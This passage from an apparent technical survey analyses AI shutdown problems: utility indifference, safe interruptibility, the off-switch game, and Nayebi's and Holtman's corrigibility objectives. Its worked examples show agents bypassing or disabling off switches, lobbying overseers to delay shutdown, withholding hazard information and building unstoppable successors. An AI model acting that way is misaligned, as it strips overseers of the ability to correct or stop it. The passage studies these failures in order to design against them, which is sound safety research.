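No such check can establish the first condition, because the model doesn't represent what the overseer knows or values. When the agent tells a lie that gains it 0.1, every path to Off stays open and the second condition can hold, but the overseer may not ask for shutdown when it is needed. Carey and Everitt assume that indifference to the request leaves the overseer vigilant, but their own example shows that this can be false.

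Proposition 17, on causal indifference, requires weaker assumptions. The designers still have to assume that the agent keeps the overseer vigilant and is cautious, at least when the penalty is large enough. But the availability condition only requires that at least one obedient policy exists. The agent may be able to build an unstoppable successor, as long as it can also choose not to, because it has a reason not to build one. The resulting agent also obeys requests that would never have occurred in practice.

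So the proof designers need depends on the agent. Suppose that in the Bypassed state of the four-state system, the overseer can still ask for shutdown aloud. An agent that faces a large penalty for continuing after a request will reconnect the switch, so the cooperative path that AG EF Off guarantees is enough. If the agent still expects to gain by running, the overseer needs enforceability.

### Learning from interruptions

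Indifference methods assume that designers can write down the agent's utility function. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong asked a related question in 2016: will an agent that learns from rewards learn to avoid interruption if people repeatedly interrupt it? They called an agent safely interruptible if it won't.

Whether an agent learns to avoid being stopped depends on its learning algorithm. Suppose a robot can take a short route worth 10 or a long route worth 8, and an overseer on the short route stops it half the time, leaving it with 0. A Q-learning agent estimates the value of a position from the best action available there, whether or not it took that action. It learns that standing still on the short route is worth 0 and carrying on is worth 10, so it values the route at 10 and keeps using it. A Sarsa agent estimates the value from the actions it takes, including the forced stops,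 so it values the short route at 5 and switches to the long one, where there is no overseer.

Arbital reports Orseau and Armstrong's main results: Q-learning is already safely interruptible, and a small change to Sarsa makes it so too. They also proved that interruptions need not prevent these agents from eventually learning to perform optimally. (They obtained similar results for a modified version of AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power.)

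The results concern only what an agent learns from being interrupted. The agents don't modify themselves, and they don't understand that an interruption will reduce their future reward. Q-learning is safe here because it assumes that the agent will always get to take the best action. Arbital describes this assumption as a kind of blindness that a more general intelligence probably wouldn't share. Interruption works by overriding the agent's chosen action, so the setup assumes that the overseer is able to interrupt.

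### Agents that seek shutdown

The opposite design makes the agent want to be shut down. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building agents whose only final goal is to be shut down, and making shutdown difficult to reach. For example, designers worried about hacking could lock the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic code and offer the agent access in return for useful work. An agent that can't break the code does the work. If it learns to break the code, it opens the safe and shuts itself down, so the new ability leads to a shutdown instead of an attack.

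This agent will follow any path to Off that it can follow alone. Designers would normally be pleased to verify such a path, but here they have to keep it closed until the agent finishes its work or becomes dangerous.

Soares and colleagues' objection to agents that want to be shut down applies here, since an agent that can't reach its button may try to frighten or annoy its overseer into pressing it. Goldstein and Robinson reply that this would be a fault in the agent's environment, which designers could correct. For example, if an agent meant to draw cute animals produces disturbing pictures, the overseer shuts it down, and the designers adjust the next version so that misbehaving leads to shutdown more slowly than doing the work. One suggestion is to respond to misbehaviour by cutting the agent's computing power until it is still running but can do almost nothing to hasten its shutdown.

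This reply works well for disturbing pictures, but it is weaker if the first provocation does serious harm, because the designers then learn about the fault too late. Goldstein and Robinson add that an overseer who notices an agent becoming dangerous can always let it shut down at once. That might well end the immediate danger, but the agent's threat succeeds because it gets the shutdown it was seeking.

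In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer tries to make provocation unnecessary by putting the agent inside two nested sandboxes, with the shutdown button between them. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible, while the inner one is deliberately weak, so that any dangerous ability lets the agent get out quickly and reach the button. If the designers fear manipulation, they could include puzzles about what other people are thinking, since solving these should be easier than manipulating a real person. The agent also has a secondary goal of being helpful, which it pursues when it can't reach the button.

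Conitzer also lists the assumptions needed to prove that this arrangement prevents dangerous AI. The designers must anticipate every dangerous ability and provide an exit for it. They must test an agent that is strong enough to escape the inner sandbox before they build one that is strong enough to be dangerous. The agent must leave and press the button immediately, and people must then stop building stronger agents. The theorem follows easily from these assumptions, but he calls them strong, and the last one is about human conduct. After a shutdown, a company might just strengthen the inner sandbox and start again.

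Successors are a problem for this design too. Goldstein and Robinson expect a shutdown-seeking agent to build shutdown-seeking subagents, because a badly designed subagent would pose the same risks to it as to people. But those risks matter to the agent only if they threaten its own shutdown. It has no obvious reason to care what a subagent does after that shutdown, and Conitzer worries that an agent might release other powerful systems to make sure its shutdown succeeds.

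Goldstein and Robinson accept that their agent may not be corrigible. If the overseer tried to replace its goal of shutting down, the agent might resist, because without that goal it would be less likely to shut down.

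## The off-switch game and the shutdown path

Neither the likelihood of a button press nor the reason for it affects the expected utility of an agent built for utility indifference. An overseer who presses because the agent's plan is harmful has the same effect as lightning striking the button. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent for which the reason matters. The agent tries to maximise the overseer's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is, so it can treat a press as evidence that its plan is bad.

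### The deference theorem

The agent is considering an action whose value to the overseer is U_a. The overseer knows U_a, but the agent has only a probability distribution over it. The agent moves first. It can act at once and bypass the switch, announce the action and wait for the overseer's decision, or switch itself off. Both parties receive the same payoff:

| Agent's move | Overseer would press | Overseer would allow |
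| --- | --- | --- |
| Act | U_a | U_a |
| Wait | 0 | U_a |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |

A rational overseer allows the action if U_a is at least 0 and presses the off switch otherwise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is then never worse for the agent than acting or switching itself off. If the agent thinks U_a could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than both.

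The proof is short. Waiting improves on acting because the overseer prevents the losses, and it improves on switching off because the overseer lets the gains through. The advantage of waiting over the better alternative, written Δ, is therefore the smaller of these two amounts:

Δ = min{P(U_a < 0) × E[−U_a | U_a < 0], P(U_a > 0) × E[U_a | U_a > 0]}.

Neither amount can be negative, and both are positive if the agent is unsure of the sign of U_a.

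Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting yields an expected 6 − 4 = 2, switching off yields 0, and waiting yields 0.6 × 10 = 6. The agent waits because waiting beats acting by 4. If it were 99% sure the action was good, acting would yield 9.8 and waiting 9.9, so it would still wait, but the advantage would be only 0.1.

### When the overseer makes mistakes

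Now suppose the overseer makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting yields

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e.

This exceeds 2, the value of acting, only while e is below 0.4. More generally, an agent that believes the action is good with probability p ≥ 0.5 waits only while e is below 1 − p, the probability that acting would be a mistake. An agent that is 99% confident stops waiting once the overseer's error rate exceeds 1%. An agent that is certain the action is worth +10 gets 10 by acting and 10 − 10e by waiting, so it bypasses the switch for any positive e.

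Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when an agent is certain of U_a, waiting is optimal only if the overseer is rational. They give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) contains a similar result: when the human is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

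The overseer may also be more prone to one kind of mistake than the other. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) covers this case, and any beliefs the agent might have. Suppose the overseer always stops bad actions but also stops good ones with probability r. Waiting then yields 6(1 − r), so the agent bypasses the switch if r is above 2/3. An overseer with r that high is still vigilant in Carey and Everitt's sense, which allows unnecessary shutdown requests, but it stops too many good actions for this agent to wait.

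An agent that waits has a reason to keep its overseer accurate, which utility indifference did not provide. If a misleading report raised e from 0.05 to 0.2, the value of waiting would fall from 5.5 to 4, so the agent would lose 1.5 even if nobody discovered the lie.

An overconfident agent is hard to correct, so designers might try to strengthen the incentive to wait by making the agent more uncertain than its evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this reduces the value the agent can produce, and that the loss is greater when the agent has more actions to choose from.

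### The game as a transition system

The game can also be written as a table of states and steps, like the four-state system.

| State | Who moves | Possible steps | EF Off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing | agent | act, to Unapproved; wait, to Pending; switch off, to Off | true |
| Pending | overseer | press, to Off; allow, to Approved | true |
| Unapproved | nobody | only the loop back to Unapproved | false |
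| Approved | nobody | only the loop back to Approved | false |
| Off | nobody | only the loop back to Off | true |

AG EF Off is false of the whole game, because the agent can act at once and reach Unapproved, which has no path to Off. A policy of always waiting makes Unapproved unreachable. The formula is still false under that policy, strictly speaking, because the overseer may allow the action and the game then ends in Approved. But this is hardly a failure of control. A more suitable requirement is that a path to Off exists until the overseer has approved the action:

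AG (not Approved → EF Off).

The whole game violates this requirement, but the game restricted to the waiting policy satisfies it. In the four-state system, by contrast, the full table satisfied AG EF Off and the policy "bypass, then stay" violated it. A designer who checked only the full table would therefore accept the agent that disconnects its switch and reject the one that waits.

A proof that shutdown is available does not show which of the listed steps the agent will choose. The off-switch game studies that choice, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive from the agent's goal, its beliefs and the overseer's reliability. None of these appear in the table of steps.

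The game assumes that the switch works. Suppose the overseer makes no mistakes but each press fails with probability f, in which case the action goes ahead. In the example, waiting yields 6 − 4f, which is better than acting unless f is 1. The agent would therefore wait even if the switch failed 99 times in 100 and the overseer could hardly ever stop it. Verifying the switch could reveal this fault, but studying the agent's incentives would not.

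### Agents with the wrong model of the overseer

The theorem applies to an agent that is already trying to maximise the overseer's utility. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that building such an agent is a difficult open problem. Even if designers succeed, the agent may have false beliefs about what the overseer values. In the running example, suppose a programming error makes the agent certain that the action is worth +10, when in fact it is bad 40% of the time. If the overseer's error rate is 1%, the agent bypasses the switch and the overseer gets 2 on average instead of 5.9.

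*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a sign error can make an agent ignore a shutdown order. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, the agent learns a human's goal while pursuing it. The agent chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the overseer knows which. The risky option is worth either 2 or −50. In one case out of ten, a sign error makes the agent calculate its value as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54.

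The faulty agent takes the risky option whatever the overseer orders, because both 2 and 54 are better than 1. If the overseer then orders it to shut down, it continues. By its calculation, no value of θ would make shutdown the better choice, so it can only interpret the order as one of the overseer's occasional mistakes. The overseer loses 50 whenever the agent is faulty and θ is 1, which happens 5% of the time. These cases alone reduce the expected payoff by 2.5, and the overseer never gains more than 2, so the agent isn't worth using, whatever orders the overseer gives.

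Designers could hard-code the agent to shut down when ordered. The overseer can then order the safe option followed by shutdown, which yields 1 if the agent works properly and 0 if it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. But the faulty agent will, if it can, avoid situations in which the overseer can give the order. Carey concludes that the theorem cannot replace a working shutdown button, and would prefer a button that depends on a small verified module rather than on the agent's whole model of the overseer's values.

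This objection makes the theorem much less useful as a safeguard, since an overseer most needs an off switch when the designers have made a mistake. It doesn't refute the theorem, whose assumptions exclude faulty models.

Even an agent with the right goal can have a reason to interfere with oversight. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that an agent that treats its goal as settled and sees no value in correction will regard the overseer's power to override it as a disadvantage. If its goal is human welfare, it has no reason to destroy humanity, but it may still gain by influencing the few people who control the switch. Clark accepts that people dispute how many real systems are like this, and that an agent uncertain about its goal would prefer to defer under the conditions of the off-switch game.

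### Whether a fallible overseer should always be obeyed

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) questions whether full obedience is desirable. In its model, the agent infers what the overseer wants from a series of orders. The paper proves that the agent that serves the overseer best obeys every order if and only if the overseer is perfectly rational. Otherwise, the agent can do better by sometimes disobeying. For example, a driverless car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch to manual driving by accident.

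The agent also becomes less obedient as it learns. If its estimate of what the overseer wants converges to the truth, it eventually follows only the orders that are best for the overseer. An overseer who gives the best order 80% of the time would end up with an agent that obeys about 80% of the time.

Disobeying orders that the agent judges mistaken is good for the overseer if the agent's model of the overseer's preferences is right. Milli and colleagues also tested faulty models and found that an agent obeys less than it should when its model omits something the overseer cares about, and obeys more when its model includes irrelevant features. They therefore recommend that agents err on the side of obedience until their models are reliable.

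They also propose a way for an agent to detect that its model is faulty. The agent obeys for a trial period, checks how well its model predicts the overseer's orders, and keeps obeying if the predictions are poor. Carey replies with a counterexample, an agent whose model gives a good action and a bad one the same label. This agent predicts every order correctly, passes the test, and performs the bad action from then on. If the good action is shutting down, the agent will ignore shutdown orders permanently.

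Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out another limit of their game. The agent can learn about U_a only from the overseer's decision. Suppose the agent could disable its switch and then run a test that reveals whether the action is good, with error rate d. In the running example this would yield 6 − 10d, so the agent would prefer the test to the overseer whenever d was below e. While it ran the test, it would have no path to Off under the overseer's control, even though it was still uncertain about the overseer's utility.

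### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The original game also assumes that the overseer has all the relevant information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that the best joint policy can require the agent to bypass a perfectly rational overseer.

In one of their examples, an overseer wants to delete some files. The overseer knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, while the agent knows whether the code for the job is the legacy or the modern kind. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

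| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the overseer does best by allowing the code on version 2.0 and stopping it on version 1.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. Under the best joint policy, the agent runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. When the agent waits, the overseer can then infer that the code is modern, and allows it only on version 2.0. This raises the average payoff to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4.

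One might expect a better-informed overseer to get more deference, but Garber and colleagues construct a case where the opposite happens. The operating system is now version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is of type A or B:

| Operating system | Type A | Type B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the overseer sees only the first digit of the version, the best policy is for the agent always to wait and the overseer to allow the code only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (3 + 3)/6 = 1. If the overseer sees the full version number, always waiting yields 7/6, but the two can get 8/6 if the agent runs type A without asking and waits with type B, which the overseer stops only on version 1.0. The extra information therefore leads the agent to wait less often.

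Garber and colleagues do find full deference in some cases. If the overseer knows everything the agent knows, or the agent can report everything it has observed, at least one optimal policy has the agent always wait. But they also prove that a partial improvement in communication, such as letting the agent send one more kind of message, can turn an agent that always waits into one that almost never does.

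These policies maximise the payoff that the overseer and agent share, but Garber and colleagues argue that they are still a concern because the payoff function may not capture everything the overseer cares about. The overseer may therefore not want a policy that maximises it. Nayebi extends their game by giving the agent a ranked set of goals in which deference comes before the task.

The agent also has less reason to keep its overseer accurate in this setting. Some overseers don't consider what the agent's decision to wait implies. Garber and colleagues show that giving such an overseer more information can lower the shared payoff, so the agent may prefer to keep the overseer less informed.

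Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes an agent that knows its action is harmful and doesn't ask its overseer. A warehouse robot is about to pull an item quickly from a high shelf, and its sensors show that a bracket is about to give way. Its overseer can't see the bracket and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. The action is worth −840 to her if there is a hazard and +430 if there isn't, so she expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would let the robot go ahead. Asking carries a penalty of 100, and the robot predicts that it would change nothing, so the robot proceeds and the shelf collapses.

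If the robot and the overseer both understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the overseer would stop it, and the pair would lose 100 instead of 840. Tong shows that this understanding can develop over repeated rounds, as the overseer learns from outcomes and from the robot's earlier questions. That helps little if the first accident is the serious one. The example also depends on the robot being unable to switch itself off, which the agent in the original game can do.

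### Agents that don't value the answer

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, questions the decision theory behind the theorem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that someone who maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by getting free information before deciding. Neth points out that this requires the agent to be certain it will update its beliefs correctly by the rules of probability. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so a realistic agent may have good reason to doubt that it will update correctly. Agents that give special weight to the worst outcomes, or that don't assign precise probabilities, can also have reason to refuse free information. Designers might want to build such agents, since many people make decisions in these ways.

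Neth's other objection applies even to agents that satisfy all of Good's assumptions. For example, an assistant might be deciding whether to book a hotel whose value to its user is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If the user always answers correctly, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because the assistant avoids the 10% of cases in which the user would dislike the hotel. But the user might mishear the question, lie, or be mistaken about their own preferences. If the user gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, which is below 40 once e exceeds about 1.2%.

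The assistant still loses nothing by hearing the user's answer. If e is 2%, obeying the answer is worth about 39.7, while hearing it and then choosing freely is worth 40, the same as booking the hotel without asking, because the assistant would book it whatever the user said. An agent can therefore be willing to hear its overseer's answer without being willing to obey it.

Neth accepts that it can be reasonable for an agent not to defer to an overseer who is more likely than the agent to be wrong, if the agent starts with sensible beliefs about the overseer's preferences. But the game was supposed to help designers who can't specify those preferences correctly, and they will probably find it just as hard to specify the right initial beliefs. Deferring in most cases isn't enough either, since a single failure could be irreversible.

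Neth presents this as a dilemma for anyone who wants to prove that AI systems will defer. Assumptions strong enough for a proof may not hold for real agents, and weaker ones that cover more agents don't guarantee deference. The dilemma is most serious for a guarantee about all agents. For a single deployment, designers might be able to measure how often the overseer misjudges a particular kind of action. They would also have to show that the agent never becomes confident enough to stop waiting for an overseer with that error rate, and the agent's confidence may change as it learns.

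## Objectives that reward keeping the switch working

An agent in the off-switch game that is confident about its task may have no reason to leave its switch connected. Designers can give it a reason by changing its objective so that it loses utility if it damages the switch, no matter how confident it is.

### Penalties for lost options

The approach comes from research on side effects. A robot that is rewarded only for carrying a box across a room has no reason to avoid breaking a vase on the way. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach than if it had done nothing. In 2020, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli published attainable utility preservation, which generalises this from states to goals. The designers choose some auxiliary goals, and the agent is penalised for changing how well it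 could pursue them.

If shutdown is one of these states or goals, the penalty complements the availability proof by giving the agent a reason not to interfere with the path to Off.

### Nayebi's five terms

Nayebi builds on attainable utility preservation. His agent plays a version of the partially observable off-switch game in which it can also send the overseer a message. It maximises a weighted sum of five terms, in this order of priority:

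| Term | What it rewards or penalises | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting alone or switching itself off | −1 or +1 |
| Switch access | minus the change in the switch's expected reliability | −1 to 0 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every sentence it sends is true, otherwise −1 | −1 or +1 |
| Low impact | minus the average change in a set of auxiliary measures | −1 to 0 |
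| Task | how useful the outcome is | −B to B |

The second term uses an indicator of whether the button works, which is 1 in a state if the agent would end up off after waiting and receiving an order to stop, and 0 otherwise. Since the agent may not know the true state, it averages the indicator over its beliefs to get an expected reliability. The indicator is stricter than EF Off because the order has to work at once, so a path that begins with the agent reconnecting the switch doesn't count.

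The weights α₁ to α₅ are positive and decreasing, and must also satisfy three conditions:

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₄ > 2Bα₅/|c_min|

Here c_min is the value of the low-impact term for the mildest side effect it registers. Suppose B = 1, c_min = −1 and the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1. The conditions hold, since 7 > 6.5, 4 > 2.5 and 3 > 2. They ensure that the better choice wins even when everything of lower priority goes as badly as possible for it and as well as possible for the alternative:

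| Comparison | Better choice at its worst | Alternative at its best | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wait, or act alone | 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1 | −7 + 4 + 1 = −2 | 1 |
| Tell the truth, or lie | 7 + 4 − 3 − 1 = 7 | 7 − 4 + 1 = 4 | 3 |
| Avoid side effects, or cause them | 7 + 4 − 1 = 10 | 7 + 4 − 3 + 1 = 9 | 1 |

Nayebi's first theorem follows from these comparisons. In a single round, every optimal policy waits for approval, leaves the switch's reliability unchanged, sends only true messages, avoids side effects, and pursues the task within those limits. The agent defers no matter how often the overseer makes mistakes or what each side knows. In the example where running some code without asking raised the average payoff from 1 to 7/4, Nayebi's agent would always ask and get the lower average of 1.

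The switch-access weight appears in none of the three conditions because Nayebi's proof assumes that waiting never disables the switch. Waiting itself doesn't, but the proof doesn't cover a case where the overseer approves a software update that breaks the switch as a side effect.

The truthfulness term also permits silence, since an empty message contains no false sentence. In the last step of the proof, the agent picks the permitted message with the highest expected task utility, given how the overseer is likely to respond. If the task term is flawed, the agent may omit a fact that would have led the overseer to stop it. Nayebi replies that the low-impact term blocks true but misleading statements that lead to irreversible outcomes. This reply does not cover misleading statements that lead to harm the agent could later undo.

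Deference does not guarantee a good result either. Nayebi gives the example of an overseer who always approves an action worth −2 when stopping is worth −1. The agent waits, tells the truth and then takes the harmful action. Nayebi proves that a vigilant overseer benefits on average if shutdown has non-negative expected value. However, he assumes the overseer is vigilant, whereas Carey and Everitt require the agent to ensure it.

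### When the agent learns the terms

A real agent would have to learn these terms from data, and would not maximise them perfectly. Nayebi's second theorem allows for both problems. Let ε_model be the largest gap between the learned and the true utility of any history, and ε_ctrl the amount by which the agent's policy falls short of the best one. The probability that the agent acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or causes a side effect is then at most

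(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model),

where the Δs are the three margins in the table. In the example, the constant is 1 + 1/3 + 1 = 7/3. If both errors are 0.002, the total error is 0.01 and the probability of failure is at most about 0.023.

These errors are very small. The agent's utility ranges from −20 to 12, so 0.002 is one part in 16,000 of that range. The requirement is also stricter than Nayebi's abstract suggests, because the abstract describes terms learned to a given mean-squared error, while the theorem limits the largest error over all histories. Suppose the learned deference term has the wrong sign in one history out of a million. Its mean-squared error is 0.000004, but in that history the agent's utility is wrong by 14. The bound is then far above 1, so it places no limit on the probability of failure. A capable agent might well seek out such a history, because acting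 alone looks good there.

### More than one round

The multi-round theorem adds subagents, which inherit the five terms, and a "control meter" that rises as the agent's actions erode oversight. Waiting for approval now might cause the agent large losses in later rounds, so the margins must be large enough to outweigh any such loss.

The size of that loss depends on the discount factor γ, which is how much a reward in the next round counts relative to the same reward now. Each margin must exceed 2γM/(1 − γ), where M is the largest possible size of one round's reward. With the example weights, M is 20 and the smallest margin is 1, so γ must be below 1/41, or less than 2.5%.

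Nayebi's appendix seems to be wrong that better weights allow any γ below 1/3 when c_min is −1. It raises only the fourth weight, but the first three must stay above it, so they rise too and M grows faster than the margin. The best weights are close to 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0. They give margins near 1 and an M near 5, so the limit on γ is 1/11.

For larger values of γ, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards, which means capping their size. A uniform cap can't help once γ reaches 1/2, because the possible loss in later rounds is then at least 2M, and no margin can exceed 2M, the whole range of one round's reward.

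If the terms and the policy are exact and the margins are large enough, the theorem gives zero probability of failure over any number of rounds. With errors, the bound on that probability grows by a factor of about 1/γ per round. For the example weights with γ = 1/50 and a total error of 0.01, the bound is about 5.8 after two rounds, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

The other two guarantees are also weak. Even if the agent never fails, the theorem allows a probability of up to 99.6% that the control meter passes 0.9 at some point in 100 rounds. It guarantees a benefit to the overseer only if every round yields the maximum task utility and there are no errors. Nayebi's case for this design therefore rests mainly on the single-round theorem, which does not cover successors or slow damage to the switch.

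### The cost of repairing a switch

The switch-access term penalises any change in reliability. If the agent repairs a switch and raises its expected reliability from 0.2 to 0.9, the penalty is 0.7, the same as for damaging the switch and lowering its reliability from 0.9 to 0.2. With a weight of 5, the repair lowers the agent's utility by 3.5 units. Better task performance can offset at most 2 of those units, so an agent that could propose some other harmless action would propose that instead.

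The result also depends on what the agent compares its action with. The 2025 version of the paper uses the switch's reliability before the action, while the version Nayebi published in 2026 uses the reliability the switch would have had if the agent had done nothing. If a relay is about to burn out and the switch's reliability will fall from 0.9 to 0.2 unless the agent intervenes, the baseline is 0.9 in the 2025 version and 0.2 in the 2026 version.

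| What the agent does | Penalty in the 2025 version | Penalty in the 2026 version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breaks a working switch | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Repairs a broken switch | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Prevents the relay from burning out | 0 | 0.7 |
| Lets the relay burn out | 0.7 | 0 |

The revision therefore makes the agent worse at maintenance, because saving the switch now lowers its reward while letting it fail does not. The revision also fails to penalize delayed sabotage. Suppose the agent starts a timer that breaks the switch two rounds later. There is no penalty when it starts the timer, because the switch still works in the next round. There is also none when the switch breaks, because it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing that round. The agent would still need the overseer's approval to start the timer, though.

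The four-part definition of corrigibility includes repair, but the five requirements on the utility function that Nayebi set out to meet do not. He never discusses a broken switch that the agent could fix. His closest remark is that the second term preserves access to shutdown "rather than maximizing access", which is a good reason not to reward an agent for adding more switches, but hardly a reason to penalise it for fixing the one it has.

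Designers could penalize the agent only for reductions in the switch's reliability. Repair would then carry no penalty, and the agent would still gain nothing by adding extra switches. They would also have to change the low-impact term if its auxiliary measures include the switch. With these changes, the agent would be willing to carry out repairs the overseer ordered, but it would still have no reason of its own to suggest them.

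### Holtman's agent

Nayebi argues for separate terms by proving that no single reward function can meet all five requirements across a class of environments. In these environments, the agent can rewire itself so that every later reward is a constant more than twice the largest ordinary one. But his five terms also add up to a single number, so separating them doesn't by itself remove the incentive to rewire. He also suggests an auxiliary penalty if the agent changes its own values. The incentive depends on how the agent judges the future. If it uses its present reward function, it would place little value on a rewired successor that does no useful work.

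*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) describes an agent of this kind. The agent's reward function is part of the world, so the agent or anyone else can change it, and the agent uses its current reward function to judge what any successor would do.

Holtman tests the agent in a simulated car factory. Petrol cars are worth 2 each until people press a button to stop their production, and −2 afterwards. Electric cars are always worth 1 each. In each step, the agent can build ten cars, or build nine petrol cars and lobby to hasten or delay the button press. Lobbying gives up one petrol car, worth 2, while delaying the button press by a full step gains 10 because the agent can build ten petrol cars instead of ten electric ones. Without a correction, the agent lobbies even if each attempt delays the button press by only a tenth of a step. If each attempt delays it by one and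 a half steps or more, people never press the button within the factory's lifetime.

The correction resembles utility indifference. When the press comes in state x, the agent receives a one-time payment of

N(x) − S(x),

where N(x) is what an agent with the normal reward function would expect to earn from x onwards, and S(x) is what an agent with the shutdown reward function would expect. The press is then worth S(x) + N(x) − S(x) = N(x), the same as no press, and the lobbying stops. Because the payment depends on the state at the time of the press, the agent also gains nothing by shutting itself down after bad luck.

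Unlike the compensation in utility indifference, Holtman's compensation doesn't grow to cover the loss if the agent neglects its shutdown behaviour. Suppose N(x) is 50 and S(x) is 20, but the agent has altered its shutdown reward function, and its successor will earn only 5 by the original one. The compensation is still 50 − 20 = 30, so a press is worth 5 + 30 = 35 instead of 50. The agent therefore has a reason to keep its shutdown reward function intact, as long as there is some chance of a press.

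The payment still cancels losses that come from the state of the world. An unstoppable second assembly line lowers S(x), so the agent is indifferent between building that line and a stoppable one at the same price. Holtman fixes this by adding a penalty of 10,000 in any state where S(x) is below a threshold of 5. The penalty also serves a sixth requirement, which he adds to the original five, that the agent must maintain the sensors and actuators it will need for shutdown to be minimally successful. In one simulation, the agent can give up one car to prevent a fault from disabling electric car production, and it does so only when the penalty is in place.

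### What Holtman proves

Holtman's proofs assume three conditions. Under C1, the agent in every state chooses an action that leaves its reward function unchanged. Under C2, rewards don't depend on which reward function the agent contains, and under C3, the laws of the simulated world don't depend on it either. From these conditions, he proves that the agent acts exactly like one with the normal reward function (plus the new penalty) before the press, and exactly like one with the shutdown reward function after it. His support for the other requirements is less formal.

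| Requirement | Holtman's support for it |
| --- | --- |
| Shut down after a press | proof |
| Don't prevent the press | the correction, and a button that is costly to tamper with |
| Don't cause the press | the same |
| Build only stoppable successors | simulations, and the incentive to preserve the reward function |
| Otherwise pursue the normal goal | proof |
| Maintain what shutdown needs | the penalty, in worlds that aren't hostile to it |

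C1 is the condition most likely to fail, since it is partly an assumption about what the agent will choose. Holtman imagines a cat that offers the agent extra petrol cars if the agent gives up its correction. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, and afterwards it lobbies. With a further penalty of 10,000 for changing the reward function, the cat must offer about 5,000 cars. But a penalty that large can lead the agent to devote many resources to protection against very unlikely dangers, and it makes the agent easy to blackmail.

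The fourth requirement also has a gap. The shutdown reward function counts only finished cars, so the agent has no reason to make sure a subagent producing petrol engines can be stopped. Holtman expects capable agents to prefer subagents they can redirect, because their own plans may change. That is plausible for most subagents, but this design does not guarantee it.

Even an agent that meets all six requirements may not be as corrigible as its designers would like. Holtman acknowledges that it may still do some "lobbying for other reasons". In his proof, the agent behaves like an ordinary maximiser of its normal goal until the button is pressed, and the correction removes only its interest in when that happens. So if the factory agent could produce more cars by persuading officials to relax a safety rule, it would still try. The 2015 definition prohibits any attempt to manipulate the overseer,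 whatever its purpose, so proving that an agent meets the six requirements does not prove that it is corrigible in that sense.

The button itself is also less safe than the sixth requirement might suggest. S(x) describes an agent that already has the shutdown reward function, so a broken button doesn't lower S(x), and the penalty gives the agent no reason to repair it. In the simulations, the agent is willing to disable the button if this doesn't affect production, and prefers to disable or press it if this raises production by 1%. Holtman relies on the physical design to make tampering difficult. For example, the agent could need a regular stream of signed messages from a control centre to keep using its normal reward function, and people would press the button by stopping the messages. To disable this button, the agent would have to break the encryption or attack the centre.

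Nayebi's and Holtman's designs therefore protect different parts of the shutdown process. Nayebi's agent has a reason not to damage the switch, but repairing it lowers the agent's utility. Holtman's agent maintains the equipment it will need after the switch is pressed, but the design relies on engineers to protect the switch itself.

### Whether the behaviour survives a small change

An objective may lead the agent to shut down in the designers' model, but the real system will differ slightly, and the agent's behaviour could differ too. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, study when an agent that doesn't resist shutdown in one setting will also not resist it in a similar one.

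(N, ε)-safety is defined on a Markov decision process, a transition system with probabilities and rewards, with a set of safe states that the agent can't leave once it enters. A system is (N, ε)-safe if, from every starting state, every policy within ε of the best achievable value reaches a safe state in at most N steps on average. This is stronger than availability because every agent that pursues its reward well enough must reach a safe state.

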